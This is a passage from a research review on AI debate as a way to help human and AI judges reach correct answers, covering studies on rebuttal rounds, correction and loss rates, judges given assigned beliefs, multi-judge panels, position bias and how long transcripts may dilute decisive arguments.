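Debate helped most judges when the text was hidden from them and did little when they could read it in full. Even then, GPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate with debate than when answering alone (p = 0.037), but Gemini Pro 1.0 was not (p = 0.1). Cutting debate or consultancy from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy.

More rounds did not help on the stories, possibly because each debater can quote its best passage in the first round, which gives the judge the decisive evidence before anyone replies. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit from more rounds on that dataset.

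When the judge could see everything, the debaters often made useful points that it failed to use. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were formal logic problems, and the judge made a logical error of its own in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of these, the debater defending the wrong answer interpreted an ambiguous question to suit that answer, and in two the judge overlooked part of the question. Another rebuttal could clear up an ambiguity, but it is unlikely to help a judge that has already ignored a correct objection.

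Judges have improved a great deal since then, yet in the pairings where debate worked, Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that judges were still as accurate after openings alone as after full debates. In a pilot on peer deliberation, Xu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy had largely stopped rising by the fourth round. The newer work does give reason to read less into a null result on accuracy, because extra turns may leave average accuracy unchanged while helping whoever speaks last, or while correcting as many verdicts as they spoil.

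A rebuttal is most likely to matter when the opening contains a mistake or omission that the other side could not have anticipated. For example, one debater might quote a contract clause that seems to settle the dispute, and the other might reply with the exception on the next page. If both wrote their openings at the same time, the second debater may have had no reason to mention the exception earlier. For the reply to matter, the judge also has to be able to check it, and the rules have to let debaters follow up on what they discover. The fixed positions in Elasky's debates did not allow that follow-up.

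Training might also make later rounds more useful. Kenton and colleagues only prompted their debaters, and they suggest that trained debaters may learn to use the extra rounds to attack what their opponents said earlier. The evidence so far is thin, because the extra rebuttal in the training experiment mentioned earlier helped only the weakened judge.

Simultaneous turns give both sides a rebuttal without giving either an extra reply. Showing the judge the finished messages in both orders then balances any remaining preference for the first or last one. However, each side can still make new claims in the final round that the other cannot answer. A rule against new evidence in that round would help, provided that enforcement isn't left to the judge.

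## When does the judge's prior belief outweigh the debate?

A judge may favour one answer before either side has spoken. A good debate should change the judge's mind if that answer is wrong, but not if it is right. Average accuracy does not separate judges who started out wrong from those who started out right. Suppose 100 judges read a debate, and 50 of them favoured the right answer beforehand. The table shows three possible results.

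| | Debate 1 | Debate 2 | Debate 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before, right after | 49 | 30 | 45 |
| Right before, wrong after | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong before, right after | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 49 | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy after the debate | 50% | 50% | 65% |

Only Debate 3 made the judges more accurate as a group. Accuracy stayed at 50% in Debate 1 because nearly all the judges kept their prior belief, and in Debate 2 because half of the 40 judges who changed their minds had been right before the debate.

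Two rates separate these cases. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong judges who end up right, and the loss rate *l* is the share of initially right judges who end up wrong. In Debate 3, *c* is 40% and *l* is 10%. If a share *a* of the judges start out right, accuracy after the debate is

*a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is higher than *a* only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *l*), which is 80% for Debate 3. With the same two rates, a group that started at 90% would fall to 85%, because it has nine judges who could switch to the wrong answer for every one who could be corrected. Debate can therefore raise one group's accuracy and lower another's even if both respond to arguments in the same way.

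### What debate did to people's beliefs

Carro and colleagues measured changes in both directions in their debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their paper appeared in October 2026, and NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has accepted it. It covers ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and 3D-printed organs, with ten pairs of claims about each. They collected verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges.

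Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then picked one of the two specific claims, rated their confidence, read a debate and picked again. The researchers wrote the false specific claims to fit the false general statements, so someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed can easily believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research. People chose the specific claim that matched their general belief about 67% of the time.

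Among the 92 people who read a debate and then simply answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither gain was significant on its own. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. The first group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

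An earlier experiment gives a similar estimate on a much more heated subject, COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. Participants judged 121 claims as true or false, such as "homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones".

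Copies of GPT-4o acted as debaters and consultants and could cite web sources, including misinformation that supported the false side. The judges could not open the sources, but they could ask questions between rounds. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
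| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges benefited most from debate, with final accuracy 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups of judges. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy so much.

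The published results of both studies contain enough detail to calculate the correction and loss rates. The first row combines the three groups that read debates about technologies.

| | Loss rate | Correction rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technologies, debate | 16% | 35% |
| Technologies, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| COVID-19, debate | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 31% | 46% |

The studies agree closely that debate did better than consultancy because it led far fewer initially correct judges to the wrong answer. It did not correct initially wrong judges more often. In the COVID-19 study, consultants, who argue unopposed, overturned 75% of wrong initial answers when they argued for the truth and 51% of right ones when they argued for a falsehood. In a debate, a judge who starts with the right answer hears someone defend it.

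In the COVID-19 comparison, however, some of debate's advantage may come from the choice of judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the same 68 people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people had also had practice by then. They were about as accurate before the debates as the full group had been before consultancy, so they probably didn't know more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Carro and colleagues used different people in each condition and did not select them in this way, which makes the agreement between the two studies more convincing.

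### Strong and false beliefs

Debate corrected wrong answers less often when people were more confident in them. In the COVID-19 study, it corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with strong confidence. Rahman and colleagues did not test this trend for significance. In Carro and colleagues' study, less confident judges gained about 4 points more from debate, but this difference could be due to chance.

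General beliefs mattered more in the technology study. After a debate, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with a true general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false one. The second group gained more, but most of its members still gave the wrong answer, and for them the prior belief outweighed the debate.

The COVID-19 study provides less evidence on this because its two groups were almost equally accurate initially. A person can distrust vaccines and still be right about cloth masks. So the study shows that debate helps people whose general views differ, but most of its claims did not directly test the sceptics' views.

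Carro and colleagues also checked whether a debate changes beliefs beyond the claim under discussion. For example, some people read about American policy on supersonic flight and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. The true answer was that the accident involved a commercial supersonic flight, and the false answer was that it was a failed test. Across all such questions, 58.4% of answers were right, compared with 50.6% on the original questions before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims, but the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

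### AI judges that already know the answer

The title of the 2026 paper states that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. When Carro and colleagues gave the AI judges no particular belief, GPT-5.2 did improve, Claude Sonnet 4 declined but not significantly, and the other large models changed little. However, all of these models started far above the human judges.

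| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss rate | Correction rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 10% | 18% |
| People (all 324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 16% | 35% |

Every AI judge in the table had a lower loss rate than the people did, and three of the five had a higher correction rate. The AI judges gained less accuracy mainly because most of their initial answers were already right, so they had few to correct and many they could lose. If people had started at 85.3%, as Claude did, and kept their loss and correction rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 77%. If GPT-5.2 had started at 48.5% and kept its rates, it would have reached about 70%.

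This calculation is rough. Each model made nearly 200 judgments, covering both argument orders, but only 14 to 30 of its initial answers were wrong, so the correction rates are imprecise. The claims behind those errors may also be unusually hard, whereas many people were close to guessing and so could easily change their answers. Still, the starting point could explain most of the contrast between people and the large models. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception, because with its rates and the human starting point, accuracy would have risen by only about 4 points.

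Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training and had little room to improve. They also suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, but they did not vary this difference in capability separately, so the experiment cannot show whether that is true.

The three small open models judged less accurately after debates, and high starting accuracy doesn't explain the drop. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's drop was statistically significant. Much of the drop came from position bias, as the models gave up correct prior beliefs largely because of where an argument appeared. Gemma was right in 67.7% of debates when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama was right in 83.3% and 42.4%,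 respectively.

### Beliefs written into a prompt

To study AI judges that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues ran each model twice on the same debates, once with the true general statement in its instructions and once with the false one. They told the model that this statement was its prior belief and that it should respond "authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". They also told it to ignore its general knowledge, but allowed it to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

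| Judge | Told the true belief | Told the false belief | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

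GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 13 points with the true belief and fell by 11 with the false one, so its average barely changed. The average improvement was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both were still wrong about most claims when their instructions contained the false belief.

Oddly, GPT-5.2 became less accurate after reading a correct case for the truth when it had an assigned belief, but improved when it had none. The debate setup may explain this. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from the general statement that matched its claim. A judge told to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist might at first be unsure which claim about American policy fits that view. The debate makes the match obvious, so the judge can then follow its assigned belief more consistently. Telling the judge which claim fits its assigned belief, without showing it any arguments,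 would test this explanation.

In the panel experiments described below, judges were also about 10 points more confident when an answer matched the assigned belief, compared with 3.5 points when it was correct. Carro and colleagues accept that some of their results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions rather than a real change of belief.

An assigned belief differs from a person's in other ways too. People's confidence averaged 58 before the debate, while the models reported 77 to 98. The models' initial answers matched the assigned belief about 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. A person who changes their mind can also draw on everything else they know, which the instructions forbade the models to do. The AI results therefore test how firmly a model follows an assigned view more than how it revises its own mistakes. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet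 4 gave 28 wrong answers before the debates. These are a fairer sample of real mistakes, though a small one.

The protocol also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%, while debate lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1%. When the assigned belief was true, consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75%, while debate raised it slightly. Claude tended to move towards whatever a lone consultant argued, but when a debate gave it two cases to choose from, it mostly chose the one that matched its assigned belief.

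For the small open models, Carro and colleagues also tried to induce beliefs by changing the models' internal activity. They had each model answer questions in character, for instance as a physicist or as someone with a lifelong fear of flying, and compared its average activity with that of its usual self. The difference gives a direction **v**. While the model judged a debate, they measured how strongly its activity **h** pointed in that direction and raised it to a minimum *τ* whenever it fell short:

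**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − *τ*, 0).

If the activity is already above the minimum, the last term is zero, so nothing changes. The method alone did little to create false beliefs in Llama and Qwen, which chose the matching false claims 34% and 37% of the time, only slightly above their ordinary error rates of 26% and 32%. In Gemma, it also lowered accuracy when the direction came from well-informed characters, so it seems to have damaged the model's knowledge instead of giving it a particular view. Written instructions worked much better, so the problem of role-playing remains unsolved.

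### AI judges with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile of each human judge, including age, politics, religion and answers to questions about COVID-19. These AI judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a profile, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

A profile raised accuracy, while an assigned belief in the technology study kept it near 50%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the beliefs they induced overrode more of what the models knew. Their false general statement also points directly to the wrong specific claim, while a profile that includes distrust of vaccines doesn't indicate an answer to most claims about COVID-19.

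It is less clear whether the profiles made GPT-4o judge like the people they described. After debates, its verdicts matched the person's 66.1% of the time with a profile and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 58% of true-or-false claims. In consultancy, agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7% with profiles, but those prompts also set stricter rules for citing evidence, so the rise may not be due to the profiles alone.

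Rahman and colleagues repeated part of the work with 184 claims about climate change, using only AI judges. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B became more accurate when a consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate when one argued for a falsehood. Debate gave steadier results. This fits the human findings, but about four in five of the claims were true, so a judge could score well just by leaning towards "true". Without human judges, the test also can't show whether debate helps people who doubt climate science.

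### Combining several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a group may do better than any one judge alone. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members never met, and the researchers counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). Three judges who are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, so the 62.5% is roughly what one should expect.

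Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. If each judge were right only 41% of the time, the majority would be right about 37% of the time. In groups where most members began with a false general belief, the majority was still wrong after the debate in 58% of cases.

Weighting judges' votes by their confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%, the highest human result in the study. This is weak evidence for the method, because the gain was only two more correct groups out of 72. Weighting had helped by the same amount before the debate.

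Human judges didn't become more accurate after discussing a debate with one another. Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose by about 5 points.

The AI panels consisted of either copies of Claude Sonnet 4 or a mixture of five models with different demographic profiles. The researchers assigned the judges' beliefs so that judges with true beliefs outnumbered those with false beliefs by one in half the panels, and the reverse in the other half. The judges read a debate, answered alone and then exchanged messages over three rounds.

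| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, must agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three different judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven different judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures in the second row count group decisions, and the researchers marked the 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. Discussion significantly lowered accuracy in the second row's panels and significantly raised it in panels of seven different judges. It also raised accuracy in panels of three different judges, but not significantly.

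Plain voting among copies of Claude brought no significant gain either. Accuracy after the debate was 53.8% with three judges and 56.3% with seven. The design makes this almost inevitable, because if copies of one model mostly follow their assigned beliefs and half the panels have a false majority, voting will be right about half the time regardless of panel size. The result shows that a larger panel can't correct a shared error, but not how well voting would work among AI judges whose mistakes arise naturally. The researchers also did not test voting in mixed panels.

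During discussion in panels of three copies, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. The table shows how often minority judges with each belief switched.

| Panel | Told the true belief, gave up the right answer | Told the false belief, adopted the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
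| Three different judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though they had reported more confidence after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in these panels, or that models commit more strongly to a false assigned belief. In uniform panels of three copies, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities was not significant. The reversal in mixed panels was significant with seven judges but not with three.

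Something other than diversity of opinion may have caused the reversal. The mixed panels varied both the models and the demographic profiles, and their members with false beliefs followed those beliefs less closely from the start. These judges may have been more willing to rely on what they knew, whoever they were talking to.

Confidence is also a poor guide to which AI judge to trust. People's verdicts were right 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75, compared with 61% overall. AI judges assigned a true belief also tended to be more confident when they were right. Those assigned a false belief tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Depending on the panel, a randomly chosen right answer from these judges had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 10 to 37% of the time. Weighting their verdicts by confidence would give the most influence to the judges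 that kept their false belief.

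## What does an AI judge miss in a long transcript?

A message can only change a verdict if the judge takes it in. In most experiments on AI debate, the judge almost certainly does, because the transcripts are short. The debates about little-known technologies contain at most 600 words, and those on science-fiction stories about 900. A dispute over a large program or a scientific result could run much longer, and a judge might then overlook the message that should have decided it.

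Debates between people show how long a transcript can be. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) includes a set of debates that average 17,579 words. *DebateBench* (2025) collects 32 competitive debates, which have eight speeches each and average 32,000 tokens. It compares models' speech scores and team rankings with the official adjudication.

### What fits and what gets used

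A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. If a text exceeds the window, the software around the model either rejects the text or cuts part of it off. GPT-3.5 had a window of 16,000 tokens, so the average debate, at 17,579 words, did not fit. Many current models have much larger windows.

Text that fits in the window can still have very little effect. Language models combine information from different parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the model gives every earlier token a score, which roughly measures how relevant that token is at this point. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mixes the information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. If token *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, its weight is

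e^(*s*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(*s*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*).

Suppose only one token matters, and its score is 8 points above the others, which all tie. Among 1,000 tokens it gets 75% of the attention weight, but among 32,000 it gets less than 9%. With a 12-point lead, it would still get 84% among 32,000. Real models do many of these calculations in parallel and in successive layers, and training can widen the gaps between scores. So the arithmetic shows how extra text could dilute a message, but not how often this happens.

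The verdict in a debate about a medicine might depend on three messages. One side claims that the medicine works, because patients in a trial recovered faster. The other side objects that the trial had no control group. The first side replies that the appendix describes a control group that took a placebo.

Consider a debate in which one side objects to the design of a trial and the other replies by citing an appendix. The judge could miss that reply in several ways. If the software keeps only the beginning of the transcript, the reply is cut and the objection seems unanswered. A larger context window prevents this, but not the other problems. If another model summarises the debate, it may write that the two sides disagreed about the trial's design and leave out the appendix. Or the judge may receive the full reply, but with so much other text that the reply doesn't affect the verdict.

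### Finding a fact and judging a case

The best-known evidence that models use long texts unevenly is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), which tested models on a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually did best when that document was near the beginning or end of the stack, and worse when it was in the middle. Those models are long out of date, and they only had to retrieve a fact. A debate judge also has to notice when an appendix answers an objection, and decide what remains of the case.

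*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) examines whether smaller models built for making decisions can replace general language models as judges. One of its tests uses LongRewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge reads a long text and picks the better of two responses. The researchers sampled 243 items of roughly 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

GPT-5.6 was right on about 82% of the 216 scorable items with reasoning and 81% without. Claude Opus reached 72%, Claude Haiku 71%, and a small decision model called Kev-4B 62.5%. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers showed GPT-5.6 and Opus the two responses in only one order, so position bias may have affected their scores.

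In the same test, context limits explain most of the low scores of two other models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1. Both have context windows of 32,000 tokens, and the software rejected most of the longest items. They were right on less than 46% of all items, which is worse than guessing, but on 74% and 70%, respectively, of the items they answered. Clef-flash had 72 items rejected too, but it was right on only 44% of the rest, so it did badly even on texts that fit. It may be a poor judge at any length.

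These figures compare models with one another. They don't show how much length reduces accuracy, because the long and short items are different questions and only 17 items are in the 64,000-token group. None of the items is a debate. The 2024 study used long debates and found that GPT-4 tended to pick the side that spoke last. But it found the same tendency in a second collection of debates, so transcript length may have nothing to do with it.

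### An attack on an attack

A judge ruling on the medicine has to know which message answers which. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work this out from the text alone. It compared the models' rankings of arguments with those from a formula in computational argumentation theory, which treats a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support one another.

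The formula, called QuAD semantics, gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Sanayei and colleagues started every argument at 0.5. An argument that nobody attacks or supports stays there. If an argument has attackers but no supporters, its strength is

0.5 × (1 − strength of attacker 1) × (1 − strength of attacker 2) × …

A strong attacker therefore weakens the argument it attacks more than a weak attacker would, and anything that weakens the attacker strengthens that argument. The table applies this to the three messages about the medicine.

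| Messages so far | Claim | Objection | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | 0.5 | | |
| Claim and objection | 0.25 | 0.5 | |
| Claim, objection and reply | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The objection cuts the claim to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The reply then cuts the objection to 0.25, so the claim regains half of what it lost, rising to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. This reverses the ranking, making the claim stronger than the objection. A judge that misses the reply would therefore rank the objection above the claim, even if it handled everything else correctly.

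Supporters raise an argument's strength in a similar way. An argument with supporters but no attackers gets

1 − 0.5 × (1 − strength of supporter 1) × (1 − strength of supporter 2) × …

and an argument with both gets the average of the two results. One debate in the study is about whether random breath tests deter drunk driving. The main claim has one attacker with a strength of 0.75 and three supporters with strengths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The attack formula gives 0.125 and the support formula gives 0.859, so the claim ends at 0.492, almost where it started. To reproduce that, a judge has to combine four arguments from different places in the debate, two of which are weak because other arguments attack them.

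GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B ranked the arguments in 19 short debates from DebatePedia, a website of arguments for and against various proposals, and in the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. The DebatePedia debates have about 13 arguments each, and the acts have 39, 33 and 11. The models received the arguments as a numbered list in their original order, without the links that human annotators had drawn between them.

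Sanayei and colleagues tried six prompts. The table gives the average rank correlation with the formula for four of them. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank the arguments | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Rank them, after three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Reason about the links and list them, then rank | 0.32 | 0.31 |
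| The same, after three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

When given a plain instruction, the models produced rankings that barely reflected the structure of the debate. Reasoning about the links first helped much more, especially after worked examples. The examples helped more on DebatePedia, possibly because they all came from there.

Models also did better on shorter debates. With the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, but 0.33 and 0.28 for the two longer acts. Every act fit in the models' context windows, so the lower scores weren't caused by text being cut off. But three acts are too few to show that the number of arguments caused the difference, because the short act may also be simpler in other ways.

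### Where an argument stands and how long it is

Sanayei and colleagues also sorted the DebatePedia arguments into quarters by length and by position. The table gives the correlation with the formula within each group, for the plain instruction and for the best prompt.

| Group of arguments | Plain instruction | Links first, three worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest quarter | 0.42 | 0.68 |
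| Second shortest | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Second longest | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Longest quarter | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| First quarter of the debate | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Second quarter | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Third quarter | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Last quarter | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Sanayei and colleagues call the first pattern a length bias because models given the plain instruction ranked long arguments less accurately. This differs from verbosity bias, which is a preference for longer arguments. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the models worked through the links.

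With the best prompt, models ranked arguments in the middle of a debate most accurately and those at the start least accurately. This differs from the 2023 results, in which models neglected the middle when searching for a fact. A quarter of an average debate contains only about three arguments, so the newer numbers are noisy, but they are a reason not to assume that a debate judge will also neglect the middle.

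The order of the arguments still mattered. When the researchers shuffled the arguments for Llama 3 70B in five random ways that kept the same attacks and supports, the correlation fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. With the best prompt, it fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently used the natural order of conversation to infer which argument answered which. That could be a problem in simultaneous debates, where a reply may not directly follow the message it answers.

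Models sometimes identified the links correctly but still got the ranking wrong. In the shortest act, GPT-4o with the best prompt listed the attacks and supports with an F1 of 0.90, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.41 with the formula's. With no examples in the prompt, its list was worse (F1 of 0.62) and its ranking slightly better (correlation of 0.51). Sanayei and colleagues found that better lists generally went with better rankings across prompts, but this case suggests that identifying the attacks and supports isn't enough to get the ranking right.

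The formula may account for part of the gap. The prompt told models to consider each argument's logical strength as well as the links, while the formula gives every argument the same starting strength of 0.5. An absurd argument that nobody answers therefore stays at 0.5 and outranks a sound one that draws a single objection. In the breath-test debate, four of the eight arguments tie at 0.5, which a model can't reproduce because it has to rank them in strict order.

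A judge with access to the evidence should not give every argument the same starting strength. If the appendix does describe a placebo group, the objection should have a strength of 0 and the claim should return all the way to 0.5. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model would give a wrong verdict. The researchers chose this formula partly because earlier work had found that its principles match human judgment, but they did not ask people to rank these debates.

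Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, matched the best of the others on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, where it often broke the required format. All these models are much weaker than those available in 2026, so the correlations probably understate what a current judge can do.

### Where AI judges and people differ

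When rating one speech at a time, the best models rank speeches much as people do. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) compared 23 models with human ratings of 631 speeches averaging 614 words. Fifteen people had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its topic. Some speeches came from expert debaters and others from automatic systems, including IBM's Project Debater and the early language model GPT-2.

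Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. Some larger ones agreed with individual human raters more closely than the raters agreed with one another. But the strong models gave lower scores than people did. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

Sternlicht and colleagues note that fully generated speeches may flow well but have weak arguments. The model's stricter scores could therefore reflect empty arguments that people let pass, or a bias against some feature of the writing. The data can't show which, because the ratings measure opinion and there is no correct score. Strong judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts, but no people rated the new speeches.

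These speeches have no opponent, so a judge could do well without working out how a rebuttal affects an earlier claim. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) used 51 whole debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models, with about 19 messages each. Five annotators judged, for example, whether each argument had reasons, whether those reasons were relevant, and whether the argument dealt with counterarguments. They also named a winner. Four other models then did the same.

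De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. The basic version is

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa, like macro-F1, can be used to detect a judge that favours one label. A model that gave every argument the same label would have a kappa of 0, even if that label was usually right.

| | People | Models |
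| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement about the arguments (kappa) | 0.86 with one another | At most 0.3 with people, on average |
| Named the second debater as winner | 37% | 62% |
| Called a draw | 24% | 0 to 4% |
| Winner matched their own argument scores | 73% | 55% |

The last row shows how often each judge chose the side whose arguments it had rated more highly. A judge that follows a debate should usually do this, but the models often didn't, and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did so only 37% and 35% of the time. Their verdicts must have depended on something other than their argument scores.

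The judges' preference for the second debater is harder to interpret. When a person debated a model, the model was the second debater, so the judges may have favoured the later position, the more polished text or the better arguments. Swapping the two sides in the transcript would have helped separate these explanations.

De Wynter and Yuan's evidence does not establish their conclusion that the models do not understand the debates. The models often marked a passage as "not an argument" where people saw one, but this may reflect a different idea of what counts as an argument. Two of the four models also often ignored the required format. People agreed closely about the arguments but only weakly about who had won (kappa 0.41), so a model that disagrees with them about the winner may still have followed the debate.

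The same models that label arguments poorly may be good at making them. After listening to recordings of the debates, people who didn't know AI was involved reported changing their views 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for people who knew or had been warned. Each group had only five listeners, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, a model's skill as a debater isn't evidence that it can judge.

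### Separating length from content

None of these studies shows that a longer transcript makes a judge miss a decisive message. To test this, an experimenter would keep the message the same, add text that favours neither side, and run the judge with and without the message at each length. The experimenter would also vary whether the message appears early, in the middle or late. Suppose the message raises the judge's accuracy by 30 points in a 1,000-word transcript but by only 5 points in a 30,000-word one. The extra text would then have reduced the message's effect. If accuracy fell equally with and without the message, length would be harming the judge in some other way.

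We found no experiment of this kind on debate judges, so applying long-context results to debate verdicts is an inference, though a plausible one.

Comparing debates with different numbers of rounds doesn't isolate the effect of transcript length, because each round adds new arguments as well as more words. *When to Trust Context* (2025), which studies whether models should believe a text they receive with a question, reports scores after one, three and five rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average fell from 50.3 to 30.0 and then to 24.7. GPT-4o's fell from 57.3 to 45.7 and then barely changed. The paper suggests that longer debates give a false text more chances to be accepted.

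*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examines ChatEval, a system in which several models debate an assessment before giving it, and offers several explanations for why discussion can make assessments less robust. A speaker with a dominant tone may sway the others, an early argument may frame the rest of the discussion, and repetition may fill the transcript with noise. The paper illustrates these explanations with a few cases but does not vary tone, timing and repetition separately.

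Some researchers already shorten what models read. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Really Judge?* that letting the context grow unchecked adds noise to judgments in multi-agent debate, so they keep only the best-supported rationale for each answer. *CortexDebate* (2025) has each agent in peer deliberation read only some of the others' messages, which cuts the input by up to 71%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* recommends finding the relevant passages first and showing smaller judges only those.

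Shortening the transcript can't help a judge that wouldn't have checked the decisive message anyway, like the weaker code judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. Selecting which messages to show can also make the judge miss the decisive one, because someone has to decide what is relevant before the judge sees it. The reply about the appendix is one short sentence about a detail of the trial, so a filter that selects the best overall case for each answer could easily drop it and keep the objection.

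## Can debate spare the judge from reading the whole argument?

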